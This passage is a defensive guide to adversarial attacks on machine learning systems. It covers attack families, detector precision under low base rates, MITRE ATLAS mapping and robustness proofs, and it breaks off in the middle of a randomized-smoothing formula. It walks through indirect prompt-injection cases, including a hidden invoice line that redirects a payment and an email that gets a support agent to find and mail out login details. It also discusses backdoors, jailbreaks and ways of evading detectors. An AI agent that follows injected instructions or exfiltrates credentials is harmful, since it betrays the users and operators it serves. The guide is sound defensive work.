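# Detecting and mitigating adversarial attacks on machine learning systems: the guidance and the evidence behind it

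## What the attacks are and what a defender can measure

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine learning system err, leak information or act against its operator's wishes. Such a system learns its behaviour from data. Nobody writes down the rule a spam filter uses to separate good mail from bad, so nobody can check that rule for mistakes by reading it. Attackers look for inputs on which the system fails, or tamper with its training data, which is called poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

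Adversarial attacks work through what a model has learned or through the data it takes in. Machine learning systems also run on servers with passwords and unpatched software, so an attacker can steal a model by copying it from a badly secured disk. Ordinary security measures address that kind of theft.

### Five families of attack

Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. For instance, researchers have altered stop signs so that image classifiers labeled them as speed-limit signs.

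Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the finished system misbehaves. A spammer who gets enough messages into a filter's training mail can train the filter to let the next campaign through. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might identify everyone correctly until someone wears a particular pair of glasses, and a test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the problem.

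In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour or parameters, usually by sending it many queries. A competitor might send a paid service several hundred thousand questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, a method also called distillation.

Privacy attacks target the training data. The best known is membership inference, in which the attacker works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training set. If an HIV clinic trained the model on its patients' records, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included effectively learns that person's diagnosis.

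Prompt injection is the newest family of attacks and is specific to language models. An attacker places instructions in text that the model reads to make it act against its operator or user. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, web page or tool result. For example, an attacker might add a line of invisible text to an invoice to make an accounts assistant change the payee. The danger is greater with agents, which are language model systems that take actions through tools such as email, databases or code execution.

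*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and wants something the model's designer has prohibited. An operator can suspend the account that the logs link to a jailbreak, but the account linked to an indirect injection often belongs to an innocent customer who opened a malicious file.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, divides attacks differently, into eleven types. One of these, the energy-latency attack, fits none of the five families. Its inputs make a model use as much computing power as possible.

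### The parts of a threat model

The term "evasion attack" leaves out most of what a defender needs to know. A threat model adds the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources, and the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. In the accounts assistant example, the attacker wants a payment sent to the wrong account. They know roughly what product the company uses, can send invoices but cannot see the assistant's replies, have a few days and little money, and attack after deployment. If the attacker instead worked for the firm that labels the company's training data, the goal would be the same, but screening invoices would no longer be the relevant defence.

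Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals for predictive systems into breaking availability, violating integrity (making the system produce the wrong result) and compromising privacy. For generative systems they add misuse, which includes getting around a model's restrictions. They also list the types of access an attacker may have: control over training data, labels, the model, source code or inputs at the time of use, and query access. Different attacks need different combinations of access. A backdoor attack, for example, normally needs control over training data to plant the trigger and later over an input to present it.

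The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe how much the attacker knows about the model and how much access they have to it. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the parameters, and can therefore calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would shift the output. The attacker can use these gradients to guide the search for an input that the model gets wrong. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see what the model returns. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between black-box attackers who see the model's scores (92% cat, 7% dog) and those who see only its final answer. An attacker who sees the scores can check after every try whether the last change helped, so hiding them makes the attack slower, though not impossible. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge or access, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

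Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks mainly as worst-case tests. This view holds less well when a company builds on a model with downloadable weights, because an attacker can download the same weights and test attacks privately, for as long as their budget allows, before sending the company any requests.

### Who can change what, and who can see it

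Three kinds of people read the attack literature, and they stand in different places.

| Position | Can change | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The model, the defence, the attack and the share of attacks in the test | Which inputs are attacks, and the result of each |
| Model developer | Training data, weights, limits on the use of its interface | The training process, the model's internal states, traffic from many customers |
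| Deployer with a rented model | Inputs, prompts, the permissions of tools, what happens to a response | Its own logs, alarms and complaints |

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, formalizes the split between the last two rows. It distinguishes Developers, who create or adapt a model, from System Operators, who embed one in their infrastructure and maintain it; a company that does both counts as both. Operators are responsible for keeping logs and checking them for anomalies, while developers who offer an interface to a model are responsible for limiting how fast outsiders can query it. The standard explicitly excludes academics whose systems will never be put into use, which suggests how much the researcher's position differs from the other two.

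A deployer with a rented model usually cannot retrain it, inspect its weights or check its training data for poison, so several well-studied defences are unavailable. The deployer still controls which documents the model reads, which tools it may call and with whose authority, whether a person confirms a payment, and how long logs are kept. These controls limit what the model can do if it is fooled, but they do not make it harder to fool.

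The Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's responsible when AI goes wrong* (2026) works through a case in which a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. It holds the model provider responsible for the base model's susceptibility and for documenting it, the platform provider for protections in the infrastructure, and the application developer for input checks and access controls. The deploying organisation is responsible for the policy that gave the chatbot access to those data. Meta and Anthropic contributed to the framework, and as model suppliers they have a stake in how it divides responsibility. It is still useful as a list of questions to settle before an incident.

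### Success rates, alarms and rare attacks

Attack papers mostly report an attack success rate: the share of attack attempts, or of attacked targets, that count as successful under the study's own definition. Both the counting and the definition can move the figure a long way. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic for repeated tries. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

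1 − (1 − p)^K

so an attack that works 1% of the time works about 60% of the time for someone who tries it 90 times. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, drew a similar lesson from its own experiments with hijacked agents: results over several attempts may be more realistic than results over one.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how its answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that translate a forbidden request into a language with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a second language model also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the "successes" were the original request translated back into English.

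Even a carefully measured rate leaves a deployer without an estimate of risk, because it is conditional on somebody attacking. The expected loss per day is roughly

attempts × success rate × share not stopped in time × cost of each success

and a laboratory can supply only the second factor, for the set-up it tested. An attack that succeeds nine times in ten costs nothing if nobody mounts it. One that succeeds once in a hundred, tried a thousand times a day, gets through ten times a day. The other factors depend on who wants to attack this particular company and on what its system is allowed to do.

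Detectors come with measures of their own. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. The first two do not change when attacks become rarer, because each looks at attacks alone or at harmless inputs alone. Precision mixes the two groups and so depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is hostile. With base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f,

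precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose a service handles one million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile, and runs a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. On a specification sheet that looks like a good detector. A day's traffic looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
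| All requests | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%. If analysts spent ten minutes on each alarm, finding those 95 attacks would take about 1,680 hours a day, or about 210 people working eight-hour shifts. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, precision would still be under 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

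This problem is not limited to machine learning. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness, and expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. Two decades later, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) surveyed researchers who had written security papers for *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, and 77% agreed that neglect of the base rate occurs frequently in the field.

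The precision of detectors for language model agents also falls sharply when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then trained their own detectors on records of agents' tool calls. One reached an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it gave a random attacked session a higher score than a random harmless one about 88% of the time. Its precision was 0.076 (about 12 false alerts for each true one) when 2% of sessions were attacked, and 0.004 when 0.1% were.

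The harmless traffic in the test affected the results as much as the attacks did. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", the benchmark's more difficult attack-free cases. A company whose staff routinely do odd-looking things will have a higher false-alarm rate than the published one, so it has to measure the rate on its own traffic.

A defender also has to check whether a false-alarm rate is measured per tool result or per task. If an agent reads twenty tool results during a task, and a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, about 18% of harmless tasks will raise at least one alarm. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, includes among its measures the share of clean tasks with at least one flagged output.

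A detector with low precision can still be useful, because alarms can trigger responses other than an analyst's review. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that more false alarms can be justified when they lead to a phone call to the customer before a large transfer than when they block routine calls. It also suggests checking only at high-value decisions, where attacks are a larger part of the traffic. In the example above, suppose that 80 of the 100 hostile requests aim at a payment and that only 10,000 requests a day lead to one. The same detector, placed at the payment step, would raise 76 true and 99 false alarms a day, a precision of 43%. The other 20 attacks would not pass through the detector, so another control has to limit them.

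A deployer can estimate precision by having staff investigate a sample of alarms. The false positive rate is approximately the overall alarm rate, because almost all traffic is harmless. The detection rate is harder to measure because nobody labels the attacks that got through. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged requests at random would have about a one in twenty chance of finding any of the five attacks the detector missed. Deployers can instead plant test attacks and count how many raise an alarm, but this only gives a detection rate for the attacks they thought to plant. The timing of the alarm also matters. Abbasi and colleagues scored sessions only after they had finished, so a high detection rate in their setting means that the victim finds out about the attack, but not necessarily before the money is gone.

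### Attackers who know the defence

A detection rate also holds only while the attacker's methods stay the same. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is tested against. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. Its non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses a fixed pop-up and web page. Its adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, though not its weights, and revises the attack after seeing how the defence responds. The assumption that the attacker knows the defence comes from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

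A defence that does well in one test can fail when the attack changes. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, and its detection rate fell from 77% to 3% when they padded the injected text. They did not test whether the padded injections would still have hijacked the agent. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences for language models. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks had success rates above 90% against the majority.

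Those attackers had skill and a lot of computing power, and most people who attack a company's chatbot have neither. A defender can use adaptive attacks to measure how badly a defence can fail, and old attacks to measure how well it copes with people who reuse them. Both results are useful, as long as nobody mistakes the second for a measure of the worst case.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that the machine learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs like those cryptography relies on, and that most mitigations have been adopted because they appear to work. Deployers therefore have to judge several different kinds of evidence. A catalogue entry shows that an attack exists, a proof holds only under its assumptions, and an experiment tests one defence against the attackers its designers chose. Incident records show that something happened but not how often, and official advice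 may rest on any of these or on none. Strong evidence of one kind cannot make up for missing evidence of another, so it is safest to consider each kind separately, beginning with the catalogues.

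## Shared catalogues of attack techniques and how to map a threat model onto them

Researchers choose their own names for attacks, so an analyst who has read about a "surrogate attack" may not recognize it in a paper about a "transfer attack". A catalogue gives each method a fixed number and a description, so that research papers, incident reports and a company's own list of risks can all refer to it in the same way. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains one for machine learning called ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems.

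### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave on ordinary computer networks. Both consist mainly of tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting in or getting stolen data out, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Some techniques have sub-techniques. For example, Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) covers changing an input so that a model gets it wrong, and its five sub-techniques include working out the change on a stand-in model (AML.T0043.002) and editing the input by hand (AML.T0043.003).

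In the data file for release 2026.07, MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which ranges from sending queries to holding a full copy of the model, and AI Attack Staging, in which the attacker prepares the attack, for instance by training a stand-in model. At the level of tactics, an attack on a machine learning system looks much like any other intrusion. The techniques overlap less, and only 13 of the 41 numbered from AML.T0000 to AML.T0053 link to an ATT&CK technique.

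Each technique entry has a description, a maturity label and a list of the kinds of system the technique applies to (predictive, generative, agentic or ordinary company IT). Mitigations have separate entries, which MITRE links to the techniques they counter. Case studies also have separate entries, each of which breaks an incident or a research exercise into a sequence of techniques.

The catalogue has grown quickly. The first row below comes from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The second comes from *MITRE / ATLAS*, a summary by LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The third is the fullest recent count and comes from the certification company EC-Council, which does not say which release it covers.

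| Release | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
| v5.4.0 | 16 | 140 | 32 | 42 |
| EC-Council's count | 16 | 170 | 35 | 57 |

EC-Council describes all 170 as techniques, but the figure almost certainly includes sub-techniques, since MITRE (2026) had 101 techniques in the May 2026 release.

Updates to MITRE ATLAS used to be irregular, with a seven-month gap between March and October 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now releases updates monthly. They also credit a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, with helping to add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many about language models and agents. The catalogue's growth therefore reflects what contributors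 had seen or thought of, and does not measure how active attackers are.

### What the maturity label can support

Since September 2025, every technique has had one of three maturity labels, which MITRE defines by the evidence of the technique's use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked on a realistic system, in a demonstration or an exercise by a red team (people who attack a system to test it). "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident targeting an AI-enabled system.

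The attacks from the previous section have these labels in release 2026.07:

| Attack | ATLAS entry | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | AML.T0015 Evade AI Model | Realized |
| Poisoning of training data | AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
| Use of a backdoor | AML.T0043.004 Insert Backdoor Trigger | Demonstrated |
| Model extraction | AML.T0024.002 Extract AI Model | Realized |
| Membership inference | AML.T0024.000 Infer Training Data Membership | Feasible |
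| Prompt injection, direct | AML.T0051.000 Direct | Realized |
| Prompt injection, indirect | AML.T0051.001 Indirect | Demonstrated |

Membership inference is a standard subject of privacy research, yet the catalogue places it at the lowest level of evidence. There is a similar gap among the sub-techniques of Craft Adversarial Data. The methods that calculate a change to the input, with or without access to the model's parameters, are all labelled "demonstrated". The only one labelled "realized" is Manual Modification, in which the attacker edits the input by hand until something works. A company that tests its spam filter only with calculated attacks leaves out this method.

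The "realized" label doesn't show how often a technique is used. One real-world incident is enough, whether it happened last month or five years ago, and whether or not the target resembled the reader's own system. The label is also less selective than it sounds. Cunningham and Dotter present the ATLAS website's filter for it as a way to prioritize threats, but 25 of those 41 techniques from AML.T0000 to AML.T0053 are "realized", 13 are "demonstrated" and three are "feasible".

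A technique can also have a different label from its sub-techniques. LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) is labelled "realized", while its indirect form is labelled "demonstrated". An analyst who maps an attack through a poisoned web page to the general technique will therefore report stronger evidence than one who maps it to the indirect form.

Some maturity labels seem inconsistent with their entries. MITRE rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) as "feasible", although the description cites several frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. This may be partly because "realized" requires an AI-enabled target and the victims were people, but ordinary Phishing (AML.T0052) is rated "realized" and its victims are also people. Anyone who relies on the maturity filter would miss the deepfake entry, so it is worth reading a technique's description before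 dropping it for low maturity.

### The NIST taxonomy, the OWASP list and ATT&CK

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2e2025, instead sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and by whether the attack happens during training or after deployment. Planting a backdoor, for example, is an integrity attack at the training stage. ATLAS describes the same attack as a series of steps: gaining access to the data, poisoning it, and later presenting the trigger. The NIST taxonomy is useful for finding research on a class of attack and its defences, while ATLAS is better for working out at which steps a company might detect an attack.

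On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft successor by Vassilev and colleagues, SP 2400-102, which is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems and their mitigations, with a new index of attacks on agents.

The draft uses "SI" where other documents use "AI". NIST's announcement expands this to "Super Intelligence", which could mislead readers because the draft also covers current systems. Its keywords include "artificial intelligence", chatbots and data poisoning, and it is meant for people who build, deploy and govern systems today. Anyone searching it for "AI systems" should also try "SI systems". Because the final text may differ from the draft, a company that needs a stable reference should cite the 2025 edition for now.

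The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, also publishes a ranked list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 version. Some of the other risks are design faults, such as excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools or authority than its job requires. Attackers can exploit excessive agency, but the company creates it, so it does not fit naturally in a catalogue of attackers' methods. The list is short enough to use in a design meeting, but its categories are too broad for describing an incident.

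ATT&CK now partly overlaps with ATLAS. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released on 13 October 2026, adds techniques that target or use AI, along with records of attacks on US water utilities and of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among the additions. An analyst can therefore file the same injection under both an ATLAS number and an ATT&CK number. A company whose security team already works in ATT&CK would benefit from recording both, because its existing tools and reports will use the ATT&CK number.

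### A procedure for mapping, with two examples

Mapping means translating a particular attack into catalogue entries. It can be done in seven steps:

1. Write the threat model, with all five of its parts.
2. Split the attack into steps, each a single action by the attacker or by the system under the attacker's influence.
3. Match each step to the most specific technique that fits, and note the number and the ATLAS release.
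4. Record the maturity of that exact entry, since the general technique above it may have a different label.
5. Look up the mitigations that ATLAS links to the technique, and turn each into a setting with an owner. "Limit queries" might become "200 uploads a day per verified seller, set by the platform team".
6. Mark the steps that match nothing. An unmatched step may be a new method, or a weakness in the company's own design.
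7. Write down which log would show each step, who holds it and for how long.

The catalogue helps with steps 3 to 5. The company has to supply the rest, and the last step usually takes the most work because the necessary log may not exist.

**A black-box evasion attack with a substitute model.** Suppose that an online marketplace uses an image classifier to reject photographs of prescription medicines, and a seller of counterfeit pills wants to get past it. The seller can submit photographs through the marketplace's API and sees only "accepted" or "rejected". They know nothing about how the classifier works, but can make several thousand submissions. In the standard research version of this attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on the classifier's decisions. The attacker has full access to the substitute, so they can use white-box methods to find a photograph that it misclassifies.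 They then hope that the marketplace's classifier will misclassify the photograph too.

| Step | ATLAS technique | Maturity | Log that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets access to the classifier's answers | AML.T0040 AI Model Inference API Access | Realized | Account and request records |
| Collects answers and trains a substitute | AML.T0005.001 Train Proxy via Replication | Demonstrated | Request records for the queries; none for the training |
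| Alters photographs until the substitute accepts them | AML.T0043.002 Black-Box Transfer | Demonstrated | None |
| Tries a few on the real classifier | AML.T0042 Verify Attack | Demonstrated | Request records, but only a handful of entries |
| Posts the altered photographs | AML.T0015 Evade AI Model | Realized | Stored images and the classifier's decisions |
| Sells the pills | AML.T0048.003 User Harm | Realized | Complaints and refunds |

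The last column shows that the marketplace has few chances to detect the attack. The seller makes the altered photographs on their own computer, where the marketplace can't log the activity. As MITRE notes, an attacker can then verify the result with very few queries, so that step is also hard to detect. The best chance to detect the attack before the altered photographs arrive is while the seller is collecting answers.

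Monitoring upload volume catches the seller only if they are careless. If a typical seller submits 20 photographs a day, an account that submits 5,000 stands out, but a seller who spreads those 5,000 over 250 accounts submits only the typical 20 from each. The marketplace could look for near-identical images across accounts or make accounts harder to open. It could also require a pharmacy licence before any health product goes on sale, which works even when the classifier is fooled.

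The mapping doesn't show whether the attack would succeed. That depends on how closely the substitute resembles the original and how many answers the seller can collect. ATLAS has no field for either, so both have to be measured in experiments.

The second example is an indirect prompt injection against an agent that a company has given access to its customer-support mailbox. The agent can search old messages and send new ones. An outsider wants login details that an employee once mailed to that address. The outsider can send email and read any reply, does not know which model the company uses, and is willing to spend a few days trying.

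| Step | ATLAS technique | Maturity | Log that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the address and infers from the reply that an agent runs it | AML.T0006 Active Scanning | Realized | Incoming and outgoing mail |
| Tests a malicious message on a similar agent | AML.T0042 Verify Attack | Demonstrated | None |
| Sends the message, which the agent reads during a routine task | AML.T0051.001 Indirect | Demonstrated | The agent's record of the text it retrieved |
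| Gets the agent to search the mailbox for login details | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated | The agent's record of tool calls, with the search terms |
| Gets the agent to mail them out | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated | Tool calls and outgoing mail |
| Logs in with the stolen details | AML.T0012 Valid Accounts | Realized | Login records |

This time the company could see most of the attack if it kept the right records. Ordinary mail logs would show a message leaving a legitimate account, which is routine. To recognize the theft, an investigator has to connect that message with the one the agent read shortly before. The agent's log therefore needs to contain the retrieved text, every tool call and an ID that ties them to the same task. Many companies would have to build this logging before they could use the mapping for detection.

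A company that defended only against techniques marked "realized" in the maturity column would prepare for the first and last steps. It would ignore everything that happens inside the agent, where the company has the most control.

The agent's permission to send mail to anyone was important to this attack, but it matches no attacker's technique. It fits OWASP's "excessive agency" well. The remedy is to require a person's approval before the agent writes to an address that is new to the conversation. The company could also remove login details from old mail so that a successful injection could not expose them.

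The links between the two MITRE catalogues are useful for the final step. Valid Accounts in ATLAS corresponds to T1078 in ATT&CK, so the security team can look up established ways to detect a stolen login. ATLAS has no such link for indirect injection or tool invocation.

### What shared identifiers are good for

Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends that teams assess ATLAS for threat modelling. In its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. It gives no measurements to support this impression, but the impression is plausible. In the email example, the developers might talk about a prompt problem and the security team about a data leak, without either realizing they were describing the same event.

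Shared numbers also let analysts compare many cases and find patterns that would be difficult to find in free-text descriptions. Anthropic summarized the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then mapped the techniques in the summaries onto ATT&CK. It concluded that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. Because these cases involve people misusing Anthropic's models for cyber activity, they do not show how often anyone attacks a machine learning system.

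Anthropic names the version it used, ATT&CK v18, which is good practice because technique names and contents change. ATLAS's AI Agent Tool Invocation was called LLM Plugin Compromise until September 2025. Poison Training Data is now Training Data Poisoning, though another entry in the same data file still uses the old name. Technique numbers change less than names do. A mapping that gives neither the number nor the release will be hard to interpret after a year of monthly updates.

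### Why two analysts may disagree

The entries overlap, so careful analysts can map the same attack to different techniques. In the marketplace example, the seller's queries fall under Train Proxy via Replication, but Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) has almost the same description. The techniques differ in the attacker's purpose, which is to prepare another attack in the first case and to steal intellectual property in the second. An analyst cannot tell the purpose from a log of 5,000 queries, yet the choice of technique changes the maturity from "demonstrated" to "realized".

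The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide treats the energy-latency attack as one type, but it could map to at least three ATLAS techniques: Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029), Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) and Craft Adversarial Data, whose description mentions inputs that maximize energy consumption. In the email example, the theft also fits Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, which MITRE added in September 2025.

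Inconsistent mapping matters most when people count incidents. If one company files its incidents under extraction and another files identical ones under proxy training, comparing their totals will show a difference that does not exist. Recording every plausible technique number and a plain description of what was seen lets later readers redo the mapping if they disagree with it.

### New attacks and general advice

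A catalogue can describe a new attack only after someone has noticed it and written it up, and the delay can be long. *Sponge Examples*, a paper on inputs that make a model waste energy, dates from 2020. MITRE's entry for Resource-Intensive Queries, which cites the paper, was created in March 2026. ATLAS had included a more general entry on overloading AI services since 2021. The newer entry added detail, including the observation that a few queries that each require heavy computation may be harder to detect than a large number that require little.

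Monthly releases should shorten such delays but cannot remove them, and Anthropic argues that shared frameworks will need to evolve as fast as the attacks they describe. A deployer should therefore investigate any step that has no match in the catalogue, because the lack of a match is not evidence that the step is harmless.

Another common complaint is that the mitigations are too general to implement. This is partly because ATLAS has only 35 mitigations for 170 techniques and sub-techniques, or about one for every five. A measure that has to address several techniques in every kind of organisation cannot specify a threshold or a product setting. ATLAS still has more mitigations for its size than ATT&CK, whose section on company networks, called Enterprise, has 44 for 706 techniques and sub-techniques, or about one for every sixteen.

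ATT&CK and ATLAS differ most in their coverage of detection. MITRE counts 703 detection strategies in version 20 of ATT&CK Enterprise, nearly one for each technique or sub-technique, and 1,770 analytics. It introduced both in version 18. According to ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025), a strategy describes a high-level approach to detecting a technique, while an analytic gives the detection logic for a particular platform. ATLAS's technique entries have no field for detection, and none of the published counts of its contents includes detection strategies or analytics.

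Deployers therefore have to write their own rules for the steps that are specific to machine learning. For the email theft, a first attempt might raise an alarm when an agent reads a message from outside the company and then, in the same task, sends mail to an address that appears in neither the conversation nor the company's contacts. This rule needs particular log fields. It will also produce false alarms whenever a customer asks for a reply at a different address, so it has to be tested on the company's own traffic. ATT&CK analytics need the same testing, but they give the analyst a starting point.

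MITRE has begun to address the testing side of this gap. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. They plan to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's software for simulating intruders. Companies could then test their systems with ready-made attacks.

### Coverage charts

Once a company has mapped its defences to the catalogue, its security team often makes a heatmap, a chart with a coloured cell for every technique that some rule or product addresses. Managers like heatmaps because they show progress at a glance.

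A cell can be coloured even when the defence behind it would miss the attack. Suppose the company in the email example has a rule that raises an alarm when its agent calls a tool outside an approved list. The rule concerns AI Agent Tool Invocation, so that cell is coloured. But the attacker used only the search and send tools, which were both on the list, so the rule would not have raised an alarm.

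A heatmap also doesn't show how well a detector works. Abbasi and colleagues' padded injections got past a detector that had caught most of the originals, but the heatmap cell would look the same in both cases. For ATT&CK, MITRE researchers writing in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* propose measuring implementation coverage and detection quality to capture the depth and effectiveness that a heatmap leaves out. Implementation coverage matters because one technique can usually be carried out in several ways, and a rule may catch only one of them.

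A deployer who needs a chart can make it less misleading by replacing the colour in each cell with the rule's name, the date of its last test, the attack used in that test, and whether the alarm went off. Most cells will probably be empty at first. The empty cells are also the most reliable, because a company that keeps no record of a step in an attack will not notice that step.

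## What mathematical proofs say about detection and guaranteed robustness

Unlike a catalogue of known attacks, a proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as they satisfy its assumptions. Some proofs about machine learning security establish limits on what an attacker can achieve, and others establish limits on what a defender can. How much either kind matters to a deployer depends on its assumptions.

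### Detecting altered inputs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors for evasion attacks and concluded that altered inputs were much harder to detect than researchers had thought. Detection had seemed easier than classification because a detector only has to tell whether someone has altered a photograph, not what the photograph really shows. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) later proved a general reason for the difficulty.

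The theorem concerns a classifier that may also reject an input. It counts as robust on a photograph, up to a distance ε, if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives an answer and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it returns a label, use that label.
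2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a stop sign by at most ε/2. The search will find an image that the detector accepts, because the original photograph is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered photograph and therefore at most ε from the original. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the answer is "stop sign".

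Nobody can use this classifier on a real neural network because the search would take far too long, but it is useful for checking published results. It needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence so far suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any that exists, either the researchers have made a breakthrough they didn't recognize or they tested the detector against weak attacks.

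Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best known. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Another detector was reported to work against changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest example of a different digit. Changes that large could turn a 3 into an 8. Most of the 14 evaluations had not used adaptive attacks.

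A buyer can run the same check on a product's data sheet by looking up the best published classifier at half the stated distance. If the product seems to do much better, the buyer should ask which attacks the vendor tried and whether the attackers knew about the detector.

The theorem requires a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never take you further than ε. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, lacks this property, so the theorem does not cover sticker attacks. It also covers only detectors that judge one input at a time, so it does not limit how well the marketplace from the previous section could detect attacks by looking for near-identical photographs across many accounts. Tramèr does not prove that unlimited computing power would fail to help in building robust classifiers, so the doubt about the 12 detectors is a judgement about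 the state of research.

### Randomized smoothing

Instead of looking for altered inputs, a defender can try to guarantee that small alterations make no difference. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a guarantee for any classifier, however large. The method works like this:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
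2. Run the ordinary classifier on every copy and count the answers as votes.
3. Return the class with the most votes.
4. From the votes, estimate pA, a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, and pB, an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up.
5. Calculate the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

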